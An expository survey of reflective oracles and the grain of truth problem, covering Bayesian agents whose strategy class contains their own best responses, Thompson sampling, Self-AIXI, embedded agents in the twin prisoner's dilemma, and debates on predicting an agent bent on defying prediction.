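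Two variants of Garrabrant's problem have no solution. One replaces the interval with a circle, which can be rotated without leaving any point fixed. The other requires agents and policies to match one-to-one, continuously in both directions. Eisenstat showed that such a matching would make it possible to choose a fixed point for every continuous function on the interval, with the choice varying continuously with the function. This is impossible. For example, the function that adds a small ε to each number and keeps the result between 0 and 1 has 1 as its only fixed point if ε is positive and 0 if ε is negative, so the choice has to jump as ε changes sign.

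Eisenstat solved an analogous problem, in which policies have to be computable with a reflective oracle instead of continuous. Let f(i, n) be the probability that the coin-flipping procedure outputs 1 when it imitates program i on input n. A single program that halts with probability 1 can take any i and n and output 1 with probability f(i, n), and every function from whole numbers to probabilities that such a program can produce is a row of the table. The diagonal argument ruled this out for total computable functions. Here the diagonal function is g(n) = 1 − f(n, n). If g is row k, then f(k, k) = 1 − f(k, k), so f(k, k) = 1/2 and there is no contradiction. The class has closure for predicting and a universal element, provided that a prediction is a probability.

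This depends on programs having only finitely many possible outputs. If they could output any whole number, a program could imitate itself and add 1 to the result. Its output distribution would have to stay the same when shifted up by one, which no probability distribution on the whole numbers does.

Eisenstat's version also avoids a continuity problem that a commenter raised under Garrabrant's post. The best response in matching pennies switches abruptly when the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2, so agents with continuous policies cannot play the game perfectly. Eisenstat's version uses program indices, which are whole numbers, so a policy can vary arbitrarily from one index to the next.

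Eisenstat left the topological question open. McCallum (2020) argues in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* that no space X has the required map, although giving the same set of agents two different topologies yields something similar. Bauer and Hanson get a positive result by changing the logic. They construct a topos, a mathematical universe with its own rules of reasoning, in which a statement need not be either true or false. There, one list indexed by the whole numbers contains every infinite sequence of numbers from [0, 1], and Brouwer's theorem follows directly from Lawvere's.

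Their construction starts from a result in computability theory. In *Degrees of Unsolvability of Continuous Functions*, Joseph Miller proved that there is an infinite list of numbers in [0, 1] that contains every number in [0, 1] computable from the list itself. The usual diagonal method computes a number missing from the list, but which number depends on how the list is written down, for instance on which rational approximations represent each entry. Miller counts a number as computable from the list only if one program produces it from every such representation. His proof also uses a relative of Kakutani's theorem in infinitely many dimensions. Eisenstat acknowledges that using reflective oracles to prove Brouwer's theorem would be circular, since the oracles' existence already depends on a generalization of it.

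### A reflective oracle that can be approximated

Kakutani's theorem guarantees a reflective oracle but gives no method of finding one. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit-computable, by describing a search that converges to it:

1. List all the queries in a fixed order.
2. At stage k, consider tables that assign each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 2^−k. For k = 3 there are 9³ = 729 such tables.
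3. Test a table by running each of the k programs for k steps, using the table as the oracle. Stop any run that needs a later query, allow for rounding, and add up the probabilities of the outputs so far. Reject the table if these probabilities already require a different answer.
4. If the table passes, look for a table at stage k + 1 that passes and differs from it only slightly on the first k queries. If there is none, go back and try another table.

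The search never runs out of tables, because a true reflective oracle, rounded to the nearest multiples, passes at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search can return to it only finitely many times. Every answer therefore eventually stops changing.

So no program can use reflective oracles to decide halting. Suppose a program could decide halting correctly more than half the time with any reflective oracle. Querying the oracle about that program at threshold 1/2 would then always give the correct answer. A program that could decide halting this way could also compute the answer probabilities of the oracle that the search converges to, since they are limit-computable. A liar could therefore compute the probability that this oracle answers 1 to the query about the liar, and output the opposite of the more likely answer. The liar's output would be certain, so the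 oracle would have to give the matching answer with certainty, but the liar would then output the opposite of that answer.

The liar cannot do this by binary search. Suppose it uses the oracle to test whether x, the oracle's probability of answering 1 to the query (L, 1/2), is above or below 0.4. It then outputs 0 if x is above 0.4 and 1 if x is below. The only consistent value of x is 0.4, and at that value the test gives a random answer.

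A program with a halting oracle can still contradict this reflective oracle, but it is outside the class of programs that the oracle covers. That class contains every ordinary program. Because the oracle is limit-computable, all programs in the class have limit-computable output probabilities. The class can't contain all limit-computable predictors, since Sterkenburg's diagonal proof shows that the class of all such predictors has no universal element.

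## A class of Bayesian agents that contains its own best responses

For more than twenty years after Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the only classes of strategies known to contain their own best responses were small ones, such as the grim triggers. In 2016 Leike and colleagues built a large class out of programs that share a reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues completed the construction in 2025. Their class contains every computable strategy, as well as Bayesian players who can learn any strategy in the class, including each other's.

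### Listing the strategies

The construction starts with one reflective oracle and lists all the programs that can flip coins and query it. Each program reads the history of a game and outputs a player's next move. A program may run forever or print something other than a legal move on some histories. The construction keeps these programs and uses the oracle to divide any missing probability among the legal moves.

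A second program, which halts with probability 1, can then use the oracle to play the completed strategy. The class consists of all the completed strategies. Completion doesn't change a program that always makes a legal move, so the class contains every computable strategy, whichever reflective oracle is used.

The 2016 version allowed only two moves. For larger games, Wyeth and colleagues use an oracle that answers a separate question about each move, and require the completed probabilities of all the moves to add up to 1. If the players have different sets of moves, they all share one oracle, which keeps track of which kind of move each question concerns. Separate oracles would not work directly, because they would have to answer questions about one another.

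### A mixture that belongs to the class

A Bayesian player needs a prior weight for every strategy on the list. If a program can compute the weights and they add up to exactly 1, the Bayesian mixture is in the class, because a program with the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts to any precision.

The weights in Solomonoff induction, which favour short programs, are harder to use because a program can only approximate them from below and they add up to less than 1. As a result, estimates of the mixture's forecast can move both up and down, as they do for Solomonoff's M.

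Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a program Q that refers to itself. Write h for the history, ha for the history followed by move a, and Q̄ for the completed version of Q. To choose a move after h, Q does the following:

1. It obtains its own text, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows.
2. It queries the oracle about Q on the earlier parts of the history, and so computes Q̄(h), the probability that Q̄ makes the player's moves in h, given what the player observed.
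3. For each move a, it computes rising lower bounds on (w₁π₁(ha) + w₂π₂(ha) + …)/Q̄(h), where π₁, π₂ and so on are the strategies in the class and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights.
4. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and assigns each move a share of that interval, which grows with the move's lower bound. It outputs the move whose share turns out to include the number.

The denominator is no longer a problem, because the oracle supplies Q̄(h) to any precision. Q never runs itself and queries the oracle only about its behaviour on shorter histories, so there is no loop. If the random number falls in a part of the interval that is never assigned to any move, Q runs forever, and the oracle completes it as it does any other program.

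Suppose that there are just two strategies, "always heads" with weight 1/2 and "always tails" with weight 1/4, and that heads comes up every time. One possible set of completions is:

| History | Q plays heads | Q plays tails | Q never halts | Heads after completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.60 |
| Heads | 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.90 |
| Heads, heads | 0.5/0.54 = 0.926 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.95 |

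Q̄ gives three heads a probability of 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.51. The probability of a run of heads can't fall below 0.5, the weight of "always heads", however long the run is and however the oracle divides the missing probability.

In the general case, completion never lowers the probability of a move, so Q̄(ha) is at least Q̄(h) times the ratio in step 3. Q̄(h) cancels, so Q̄(ha) is at least w₁π₁(ha) + w₂π₂(ha) + …, which is at least as large as any one of its terms. Q̄ therefore dominates every strategy in the class, and it is also in the class. It may not be exactly the Bayesian mixture, because the oracle has added probability that came from no strategy, but the convergence theorems need only dominance.

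### Best responses over an endless future

Suppose Ann knows the game and believes that each opponent plays like Q̄. For her, the game and the opponents form one environment, and a program with access to the oracle can compute the environment's probabilities to any precision.

She also has to consider all later rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the rounds after the next 66 contribute less than 0.1% of the largest possible total. A program that plans 66 rounds ahead can therefore compute the value of each move to within 0.1% of that total. Planning further ahead gives more precision.

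Precision doesn't help when two moves have exactly the same value. A program that waits for one to pull ahead will wait forever.

Like the agents that Fallenstein and colleagues designed for one-shot games, Ann's program decides with a single query that compares the two values. If they are equal, either answer is optimal.

Ann's best response is therefore a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class and Q̄ dominates it. Opponents who expect her to play like Q̄ have a grain of truth about what she does.

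Every such decision problem also has a deterministic best response, for example one that plays heads at every tie. Leike and colleagues note that these deterministic responses are typically not in the class. A program that always played heads at ties would have to recognize exact ties, which the oracle's answers don't reveal.

### Two learners play matching pennies

Wyeth and colleagues' construction meets the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. If each player in a repeated game with computable payoffs best-responds to the belief that the others play like Q̄, then with probability 1, play comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Leike and colleagues said in 2016 that this followed immediately, but the theorem needs a class of strategies and they had constructed a class of environments. They also thought every player had to know that the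 others were Bayesian, but this is unnecessary.

The result may seem odd for matching pennies, since a Bayesian player has no reason to randomize. To see how it comes about, suppose that Ann wins if the coins match, Bob wins if they differ, and both care only about the current round. Early on, Ann might think that Bob will play heads with probability 0.7, in which case she plays heads for certain. By dominance, however, both players' forecasts eventually stay within 0.1 of the true probabilities. From then on:

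1. Suppose Ann's forecast of heads is above 1/2. She plays heads for certain. Bob gives this a probability of at least 0.9, so he plays tails for certain. But then Ann's forecast of heads can be at most 0.1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose her forecast is below 1/2. She plays tails, Bob expects it and plays heads, and her forecast of heads must be at least 0.9. This is a contradiction too.
3. Ann's forecast is therefore exactly 1/2. So is Bob's, because otherwise he would play one side for certain, and Ann's forecast would be close to 0 or 1.

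Both players are now asking the oracle about exact ties, where it may randomize. Their forecasts of 1/2 become more and more accurate, so the oracle's answers must approach fair coin flips. Neither player set out to randomize, and nobody tuned the forecasts to equal exactly 1/2. The argument works for every reflective oracle, so any oracle that meets the definition must give the answers that produce these ties.

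### Players who do not know the game

The theorem assumes that the players know their own payoffs and can see each other's moves. Suppose instead that a player knows nothing about the game, not even that it has an opponent. Its prior covers every environment that a program with the oracle can produce, including some that contain other players of its own kind. The prior still has a grain of truth, but this no longer guarantees the theorem's conclusion.

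Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, although the second could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads. Each player's prior gives a very high probability to environments that give no further reward if the player departs from its pattern, so each expects to do worse by departing as long as its pattern earns something.

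So neither player ever departs, and neither finds out that the danger is imaginary. Their forecasts of what actually happens become accurate, yet play never approaches an equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues use a similar construction, in which suitable priors make any set of deterministic strategies look optimal to the players who use them. They conclude that rational learning with a grain of truth does not guarantee an equilibrium that is optimal in fact.

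The remedy in both the 2016 and 2025 papers is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. An ordinary Bayesian agent maximizes its payoff averaged over all its hypotheses. A Thompson sampler draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Then it updates on what it has seen and draws again. It has to follow each hypothesis long enough to cover all but a small share of the discounted future. If each round counts for 90% as much as the last, covering all but 1% takes 44 rounds. The share left out shrinks towards zero over time, so the periods get longer.

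Suppose the second player in the example gives 1% to the truth and 99% to the imaginary punishment. If it switches to tails, tails, heads, it expects to win about 1% of the rounds, compared with the third it wins now, so a Bayesian agent never switches. The evidence doesn't change these odds, because both hypotheses fit everything that has happened. A Thompson sampler, however, picks the true hypothesis about once in every hundred draws. If the first player keeps to its pattern, the sampler then wins the next round, which permanently rules out the punishment. The probability that it picks the true hypothesis at least once in 500 draws is over 99%.

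The resulting theorem covers any computable game, including games that never repeat. There are limit-computable Thompson samplers such that, for every ε, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response converges to 1.

Here, "best response" means only that a strategy does as well as the best one available after the actual history. An agent that has tested a real punishment and lost everything therefore counts as optimal, because nothing it could do now would earn more. The players may also remain wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes. But when the players know each other's strategies from the start, the class contains equilibria in which everyone would play well even after histories that never occur.

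Thompson sampling also requires more of the prior, whose weights must add up to 1 and be computable to any precision by a program with the oracle. Otherwise, the sampler might never finish drawing a hypothesis. A Thompson sampler needs the weight of each hypothesis, but the construction of Q produces a dominant mixture, so it does not solve this problem. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but Wyeth and colleagues do not know whether the completed weights would still add up to 1.

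### How the class avoids the impossibility theorems

The new class meets three of Nachbar's four conflicting conditions. Players can learn every strategy in the class because Q̄ dominates them all. The class satisfies caution and symmetry because any computable change to one of its strategies, such as exchanging heads and tails, gives another strategy in the class. It is consistent because it contains the best responses.

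The class fails the fourth condition, purity, which requires every strategy that randomizes to have a deterministic counterpart that makes only moves the original might make. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy with no such counterpart. In round t it queries the oracle about whether the t-th program on the list is more likely to play heads or tails, then plays the opposite of the likelier move. Every deterministic strategy in the class comes from some program on the list. If it comes from the t-th program, its move in round t is one that the strategy of Wyeth and colleagues never makes, so it can't be the counterpart.

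This is the diagonal argument again, but here it proves only that certain deterministic strategies are missing from the list. The contrary strategy is on the list. When it reaches its own entry, it would have to do the opposite of what it does, like the liar program, so it tosses a fair coin.

Nachbar's proof relies on a deterministic best response that the evil twin can counter. In matching pennies, Ann's best response eventually depends on the oracle's random answers. A twin that makes the same query gets an answer independent of hers, so if it plays the opposite of that answer, it wins only half the time.

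Foster and Young ruled out exact ties by adding small random amounts to the payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues answer first that their class is countable, so it cannot accommodate payoffs that are arbitrary real numbers. With probability 1, no program can compute a number drawn from a continuous range, even with the oracle.

This answer restricts the games to those with computable payoffs, and Foster and Young's theorem still holds for the payoffs they had in mind. The restriction seems mild, though, because payoffs rounded to a billionth of a cent are computable, and the convergence theorem holds for them.

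The second answer explains how exact ties can arise. Some of the programs behind Ann's forecast never halt, and the oracle completes them. Suppose the programs that halt only narrow her forecast of heads to between 0.48 and 0.51. In the example from Foster and Young's game, she was indifferent at 1.99/4.02, or about 0.495. The oracle can complete the remaining programs so that her forecast is exactly 1.99/4.02.

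*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) avoids the impossibility theorems without building a class. It assumes that AI agents have a grain of truth about each other. Following Norman, it requires them to learn only along the path of actual play, and it excludes the adversarial games in which Norman found that the conflict persists. This approach makes the result easier to apply to existing language models, but it assumes the property that Leike, Wyeth and their colleagues set out to prove.

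### A predictor that describes its whole class

The mixture Q̄ is in the class, so other members can consult its forecasts. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studied, for predictors of bit sequences, whether such a mixture's forecasts also contain enough information to reconstruct every other member. The class there consists of the completed programs that forecast the next bit, and its standard predictor is constructed in the same way as Q̄, with weights that favour short descriptions.

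One direction is straightforward. The oracle can supply a member's forecasts, so anything a program can compute from them is also in the class. For the other direction, Kusum changes the standard predictor so that it stores the whole class in its forecasts for the unusual histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on.

We can number all the pairs of a program and a history. Suppose pair 12 consists of a program and the history 0110, after which the program gives probability 0.6 to the next bit being 1. The new predictor encodes this 0.6 in its forecast after the twelfth special history, which is eleven 1s followed by a 0. There it gives a 1 probability 1/3 + 0.6/3, or about 0.533. Anyone who can look up this forecast can multiply it by 3 and subtract 1 to recover the 0.6.

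The change affects at most one forecast along any sequence, because a sequence passes through at most one of the special histories, at its first 0. The changed forecast always lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so the extra log loss is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, however long the sequence. The new predictor therefore still dominates the class. The members of the class are exactly the predictors that an ordinary program can compute with access to the new predictor's forecasts.

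Most of the forecasts needed to reconstruct the class are for histories that never occur, so someone who only watched the predictor at work could not reconstruct it. Kusum also leaves open whether the standard predictor has the same property without the change, and whether any dominant member of the class lacks it.

In general, one probability measure can dominate another without the second being computable from the first. For any predictor that gives every finite string positive probability, Kusum constructs a second predictor whose probabilities are always within a factor of two of the first one's, but which no program can compute from the first one's forecasts. The second predictor may lie outside the class, so this does not settle whether dominance is enough within the class.

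### One oracle for everyone

If the reflective oracle is limit-computable, the class lies strictly between the computable strategies and the limit-computable ones. It includes more than the computable strategies because it contains Q̄, which dominates all of them, and by Putnam's argument no computable strategy can do that. An ordinary computer can still approximate every strategy in the class. Leike and colleagues called their solution "purely theoretical" but suggested that such approximations might lead to practical methods.

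The most serious objection is that all the players must use the same oracle. If Bob's program queries a different one, his strategy may not be in Ann's class, and then she is not guaranteed to learn to predict him.

His strategy could be almost anything. If a program never halts, a reflective oracle may complete it in any way, so every probability measure belongs to the class of some reflective oracle. Each oracle's class is countable, so no single class can cover everything that players with other oracles might do. Wyeth and colleagues do not know whether any measures besides the computable ones belong to every reflective oracle's class.

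They also leave open whether reflective oracles are in some sense the central solution to the grain of truth problem or one of many. Meulemans and colleagues have since found another. A reflective oracle completes programs that never halt in an arbitrary way that is unrelated to how simple the programs are, and this affects every forecast of the mixture. Meulemans and colleagues' oracle answers questions only about the forecasts of one universal mixture, which averages over programs that use the same oracle and counts only the output those programs produce.

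This is closer to Solomonoff's original idea, but all agents must share one prior as well as one oracle. Each agent can make only a limited number of queries per action, so it can plan any fixed number of steps ahead but not over an infinite future.

Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their results are far removed from real players. They see no convincing reason why a Bayesian should start by playing a Nash equilibrium. For example, someone whose opponent at rock-paper-scissors has usually chosen rock will naturally choose paper. They prove only that such players end up near an equilibrium if they share an oracle, and they find it hard to see what could justify that assumption.

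They do consider it "at least distantly plausible" that people's beliefs and strategies have the grain of truth property, because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. People have roughly equal computing power and have to stop reasoning about each other's reasoning at some point, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how they stop. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle. They find the assumption most sensible for a single agent that uses the same oracle to predict both its environment and itself.

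## Agents that predict their own actions

A Bayes-optimal player predicts everyone's moves except its own, because it works out the best move for every situation it might later face. This planning takes a lot of computation. An agent with two actions, which sees one of two percepts after each, has about a trillion possible histories to consider over 20 steps, and it has to start again after every new percept. People often decide differently. Someone thinking of joining a gym can predict how often she will go instead of working out the ideal training schedule.

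### Choosing one action and predicting the rest

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), proposed an agent called Self-AIXI that decides in this second way. Like AIXI, it has a Bayesian mixture ξ over environments. It also has a mixture ζ over policies (another word for strategies). Its own past actions are its data about which policy it is following. After a history h, it takes the action a with the highest value of

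Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · (r + γV(h, a, e)).

Here r is the reward in the percept e, and γ is the weight of the next step relative to this one. V is the expected discounted reward from then on if the agent's later actions follow ζ. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every future step. Self-AIXI keeps only the first maximum and replaces the others with averages, which an agent can estimate by sampling a few possible futures.

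To see how this can replace planning, suppose the agent repeatedly faces a two-step task. Turning left gives a reward of 1, and turning right leads to a second choice, between rewards of 4 and 0. If ζ at first assigns equal probability to the two options in the second choice, the expected reward for turning right is 2 (ignoring discounting), so the agent turns right. It then chooses the reward of 4, and ζ learns from this. The expected reward for turning right rises towards 4, although the agent never planned two steps ahead. In longer tasks, good later choices become predictable first, and earlier choices then improve.

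The game-playing program MuZero uses a related method, training a network to predict the moves its own search selects. In small experiments by Catt and colleagues, an approximation to Self-AIXI beat a comparable approximation to AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

### Whether the policy is in its own class

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, but they had to assume that the class ζ covers includes the policy Self-AIXI follows. Otherwise ζ might never learn to predict that policy. They suggested adding the missing policy to the class with positive weight.

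Adding a mixture to its own class is harmless because the average stays the same, as with the two coins. But adding Self-AIXI's policy changes ζ, which changes the values of the actions. The agent that maximizes the new values may follow a different policy, which may also be missing from the class.

Wyeth and colleagues closed this gap by using their class of policies that share a reflective oracle. This class already contains a ζ that dominates every member. Self-AIXI's policy is in the class for the same reason that best responses are, so ζ can learn it. The environments may also be programs that use the same oracle.

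They also corrected a formula in the original paper, which weighted the policies by their probabilities before the current action instead of after it. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1/2 to each of two policies. One starts jobs and finishes them, while the other never starts a job and would abandon any job already started. Starting has a reward of −2 and finishing has a reward of 3. Under the original formula, the value of starting is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The corrected value is 3 − 2 = 1, because only the first policy starts jobs, so an agent that starts will finish.

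Catt and colleagues also assumed, without proof, that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". They did so to exclude cases such as the earlier task with the reward for turning left raised from 1 to 3. Turning right still seems to be worth 2, so the agent always turns left, never faces the second choice, and may never learn that it would have taken the 4. The assumption limits how far the agent's predicted behaviour can fall short of the best behaviour after actions it doesn't take. If each step counts for 90% as much as the last, this shortfall must on average be less than about 11% larger than the shortfall after the actions it does take.

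The assumption is plausible, because an agent that has always taken the larger reward elsewhere has some evidence that it would do so here. Catt and colleagues conjectured that it holds except in some exotic classes. Wyeth and colleagues called it slightly unnatural and left it unproved. Meulemans and colleagues then disproved the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, they found a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never comes to act optimally, even judged by its own forecasts of the environment. The agent's policy is in its class in this example, so closure alone does not let self-prediction replace planning. An agent that plans further and further ahead over time doesn't need the assumption.

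### Hypotheses that contain the agent

Self-AIXI learns about its own policy from its actions, but not about the environment, because it keeps separate beliefs about the two. The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues have a single set of beliefs about both. Each hypothesis is a universe, which assigns probabilities to whole histories of actions and percepts and so describes the agent together with its environment. The agent uses the mixture of these universes, ρ, to predict its next action and the percept that follows. Language models that work as agents similarly predict a single sequence of actions and observations.

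After each action and each percept, the agent updates its beliefs about the entire universe. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, assuming that percepts follow ρ's forecasts given the history and the action. If ρ dominates the true universe, its forecasts of both the percepts and the agent's own actions converge to the truth. But the true universe includes the agent, whose behaviour depends on its prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe that the prior has to dominate.

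### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues obtain a class of universes with closure for learning by considering programs that print a history bit by bit and can query an oracle about ρ, the mixture of all these programs. Given a query (b, p, h), the oracle compares p with the probability that ρ gives the bit b after the history h. Like a reflective oracle, it returns 1 if the probability is above p and 0 if it is below, and may answer randomly if the two are equal. If the oracle meets these conditions, ρ is a reflective universal inductor. Unlike a reflective oracle, this oracle answers queries only about the mixture, not about individual programs, and it leaves out programs that get stuck instead of completing them.

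Suppose a program C with weight 0.1 queries an oracle on whether ρ gives the first bit a probability above 0.5 of being a 1, then prints the opposite of the answer. Let the other programs contribute 0.46 to ρ's probability of a 1. If the oracle always answers 1 (yes), C prints 0 and the total is 0.46, so the answer is wrong. If it always answers 0 (no), C prints 1 and the total is 0.56, so the answer is wrong again. The only consistent oracle answers 1 with probability 0.6. C then prints 1 with probability 0.4, which brings the total to 0.5.

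The existence theorem guarantees an oracle that meets the conditions for every prior that gives each program a positive weight and that a program can approximate from below. The oracle may not be unique. The proof requires each program to set a limit on its queries for the next bit before it makes any of them, so agents with this oracle cannot plan over an infinite future, though they can plan further ahead and more precisely as time passes. Universes that contain such agents are in the class if the rest of the universe also obeys the limit on queries.

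### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Beliefs about whole universes matter most when an agent meets a copy of itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

Let c be the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and d the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 1 + 2d, so cooperating is better if c − d is more than 1/2. If the agent learns nothing about the twin from its own action, c equals d and defecting is better by 1. If the agent is certain that the twin will act as it does, c is 1, d is 0, and cooperating is better by 1.

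Meulemans and colleagues also consider players who are copies but don't know it. The players repeat the game and care only about the current round. Each assigns prior probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. Then c − d equals the player's current probability that the other is a copy, so the player cooperates once that probability exceeds 1/2.

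Suppose α is 0.2. Both players start by defecting. A copy is certain to match the player's moves, while a stranger matches them only by coincidence, so every matching round favours the copy. If the prior weights of the policies that would have defected so far are as in the second column, the players begin to cooperate in round 4:

| Rounds of mutual defection | Prior weight of policies that fit | Probability of a copy | Next move |
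|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

From then on they always cooperate. But if policies that defect forever have a total weight of 0.1, players with α of 1/11 or less never start cooperating.

A causal decision theorist objects that this confuses evidence with influence. The players move at the same time, and neither can affect what the other does. A causal agent therefore uses the same probability that the twin cooperates when evaluating each of its own actions. Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects, so the agent defects even when it is certain that the twin is a copy of itself. The causal theorist can accept that twins who cooperate get more than twins who defect, and still deny that either twin's choice made the other cooperate.

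Meulemans and colleagues favour evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. They argue that it opens new routes to cooperation and suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for causal interventions. Neither reason answers the objection, because causal decision theorists dispute that this cooperation is rational, and ease of modelling is a separate question from rationality.

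They also argue that simplicity favours a large α. If a policy takes 100 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 100, while one with two unrelated policies takes about 200. But although a copy is far more probable than any particular unrelated policy, there are about 2^100 possible policies of that length, and their combined weight can rival the copy's. Simplicity therefore gives copies a substantial prior probability, but not necessarily one above 1/2.

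### Subjective embedded equilibrium

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so Meulemans and colleagues define a new kind of equilibrium that allows for it. Policies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is a best response to its own mixture ρ, with the agent's actions counted as evidence about the others.
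- Each agent's mixture gives the correct probabilities to the histories that the agents' policies actually produce.

In an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, the agents' probabilities for any event may be off by up to ε. The convergence theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. It assumes that every player's ρ dominates the true universe and gives every finite history positive probability. Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0, there is a time after which play forms an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. A similar theorem covers more general environments, where agents may have private information.

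Mutual defection is also such an equilibrium, and the prior determines which one the players reach. If each player treats its own actions as uninformative about the other players, the theorem gives Kalai and Lehrer's result that play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium.

In general environments, self-prediction adds less than these examples suggest. An agent without a self-model can also learn to cooperate with its twin if one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies its moves. Meulemans and colleagues show that both kinds of agent have the same set of subjective equilibria in this setting. However, the agent without a self-model cooperates because it falsely believes that its moves cause its twin's, and this hypothesis is harder to justify than the hypothesis that its opponent is similar to it.

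Self-prediction can also improve forecasts. On average, an agent with linked beliefs about itself and its environment does no worse in total log loss than one that treats the two as independent. But this average weights universes by the agent's own prior, so the advantage is real only if similar agents are as common as the agent assumes.

### Actions the agent is sure it will not take

The better an agent predicts its own actions, the less it knows about what would follow from the alternatives. If ρ gives an action probability zero, the forecast of what would follow is 0/0, which is undefined. The convergence theorem therefore requires ρ to give every history a positive probability. Including a universe where everything is random is an easy way to meet this requirement.

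Giving an action a tiny probability makes the forecast of its consequences defined, but doesn't make it reliable. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it and its twin will both cooperate, which would give it a payoff of 2. Its estimate of what would happen if it defected depends entirely on how it divides the remaining 0.1%. If it assigns all of that to both defecting, it expects a payoff of 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it assigns all of it to defecting alone, it expects 3, so it defects. With an even split, it expects 2, the same as from cooperating.

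The same problem arises when the agent is certain to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues define the missing forecast as the limit of the forecasts of less certain agents, as their probability of cooperating approaches 1. Different sequences of such agents can give different limits, so the forecast has to be specified as part of the equilibrium.

Experience may never correct these forecasts. If the universes within the 0.1% agree about everything that has happened so far, observing those events does not change their relative weights. So an agent that predicts its own actions perfectly can still keep expecting an imaginary punishment, like the one that kept two players of matching pennies repeating their patterns.

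Thompson sampling dealt with a similar problem for agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting it to embedded agents for future work. One difficulty is that cooperation between two copies of an agent depends on each taking its own move as evidence of the other's, but copies that draw different hypotheses may no longer act alike.

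## Simulating an equal with limited time and memory

Most of the agents so far have had no time limit, and many relied on an oracle that no computer can supply. Real programs have limited steps and memory, so whether one can simulate another depends partly on which has more of each. Two philosophers made this point in the 1960s, in a dispute about whether people are predictable.

### A person bent on defying prediction

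In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argued that some choices cannot be predicted even in a deterministic world. He imagined someone who wants above all to falsify any prediction of his choice. This person knows all the information the predictor uses and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implies that he will turn his head to the left, he works this out and turns it to the right. The predictor therefore either derives a false prediction from the information or cannot derive one at all.

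Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the chooser derives it himself. A third person who watches both of them might do better, but the chooser can try to defy that person too. Scriven noted that someone with n options can falsify n − 1 predictors at once. He also thought the argument applied to computers, since it is easy to program one to defy predictions.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument rests on an unstated assumption that the predictor and the chooser, whom they call the avoider, both have time to finish their calculations. If the predictor didn't have time to finish, its failure shows only that this predictor was too slow. But it is certain to fail only if the avoider also had time to duplicate the prediction. Each one's calculation has to cover the other's, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept that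 both could finish.

Suppose the predictor and the avoider both work by simulation, which takes at least one step for each step simulated, and the avoider has 1,000 steps. A predictor with 900 steps can't run the avoider to the end, so it has to guess, and the avoider has time to reproduce the guess and do the opposite. A predictor with 1,100 steps can run the avoider to the end. The avoider runs out of time before it computes the prediction, so it has to choose in some other way, and the predictor predicts that choice correctly. No pair of budgets lets both finish simulating each other, for the same reason that two programs that run each other never halt.

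Lewis and Richardson grant that for every predictor there is a possible avoider who defeats it. Scriven needed a single avoider who defeats every predictor, and that doesn't follow. He could give the avoider unlimited time, but then the predictor could have unlimited time too, and neither would ever stop. Their reply seems right. An avoider with a deadline is unpredictable only to predictors with too little time or memory.

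The predictor's location also matters. Rummens and Cuypers, who later took up the same paradox, distinguish prediction by a being inside the universe from prediction by an observer outside it, whose forecasts are not part of the universe they describe.

### What two inference devices cannot do to each other

David Wolpert proved a related theorem that doesn't involve time or computation. He published it in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and restated it more simply in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

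In each possible history of the universe, an inference device has a set-up, which includes the question it must answer, and it concludes "yes" or "no". The device infers a quantity if, for each possible value, it has a set-up that guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be correct in every history in which the device has that set-up.

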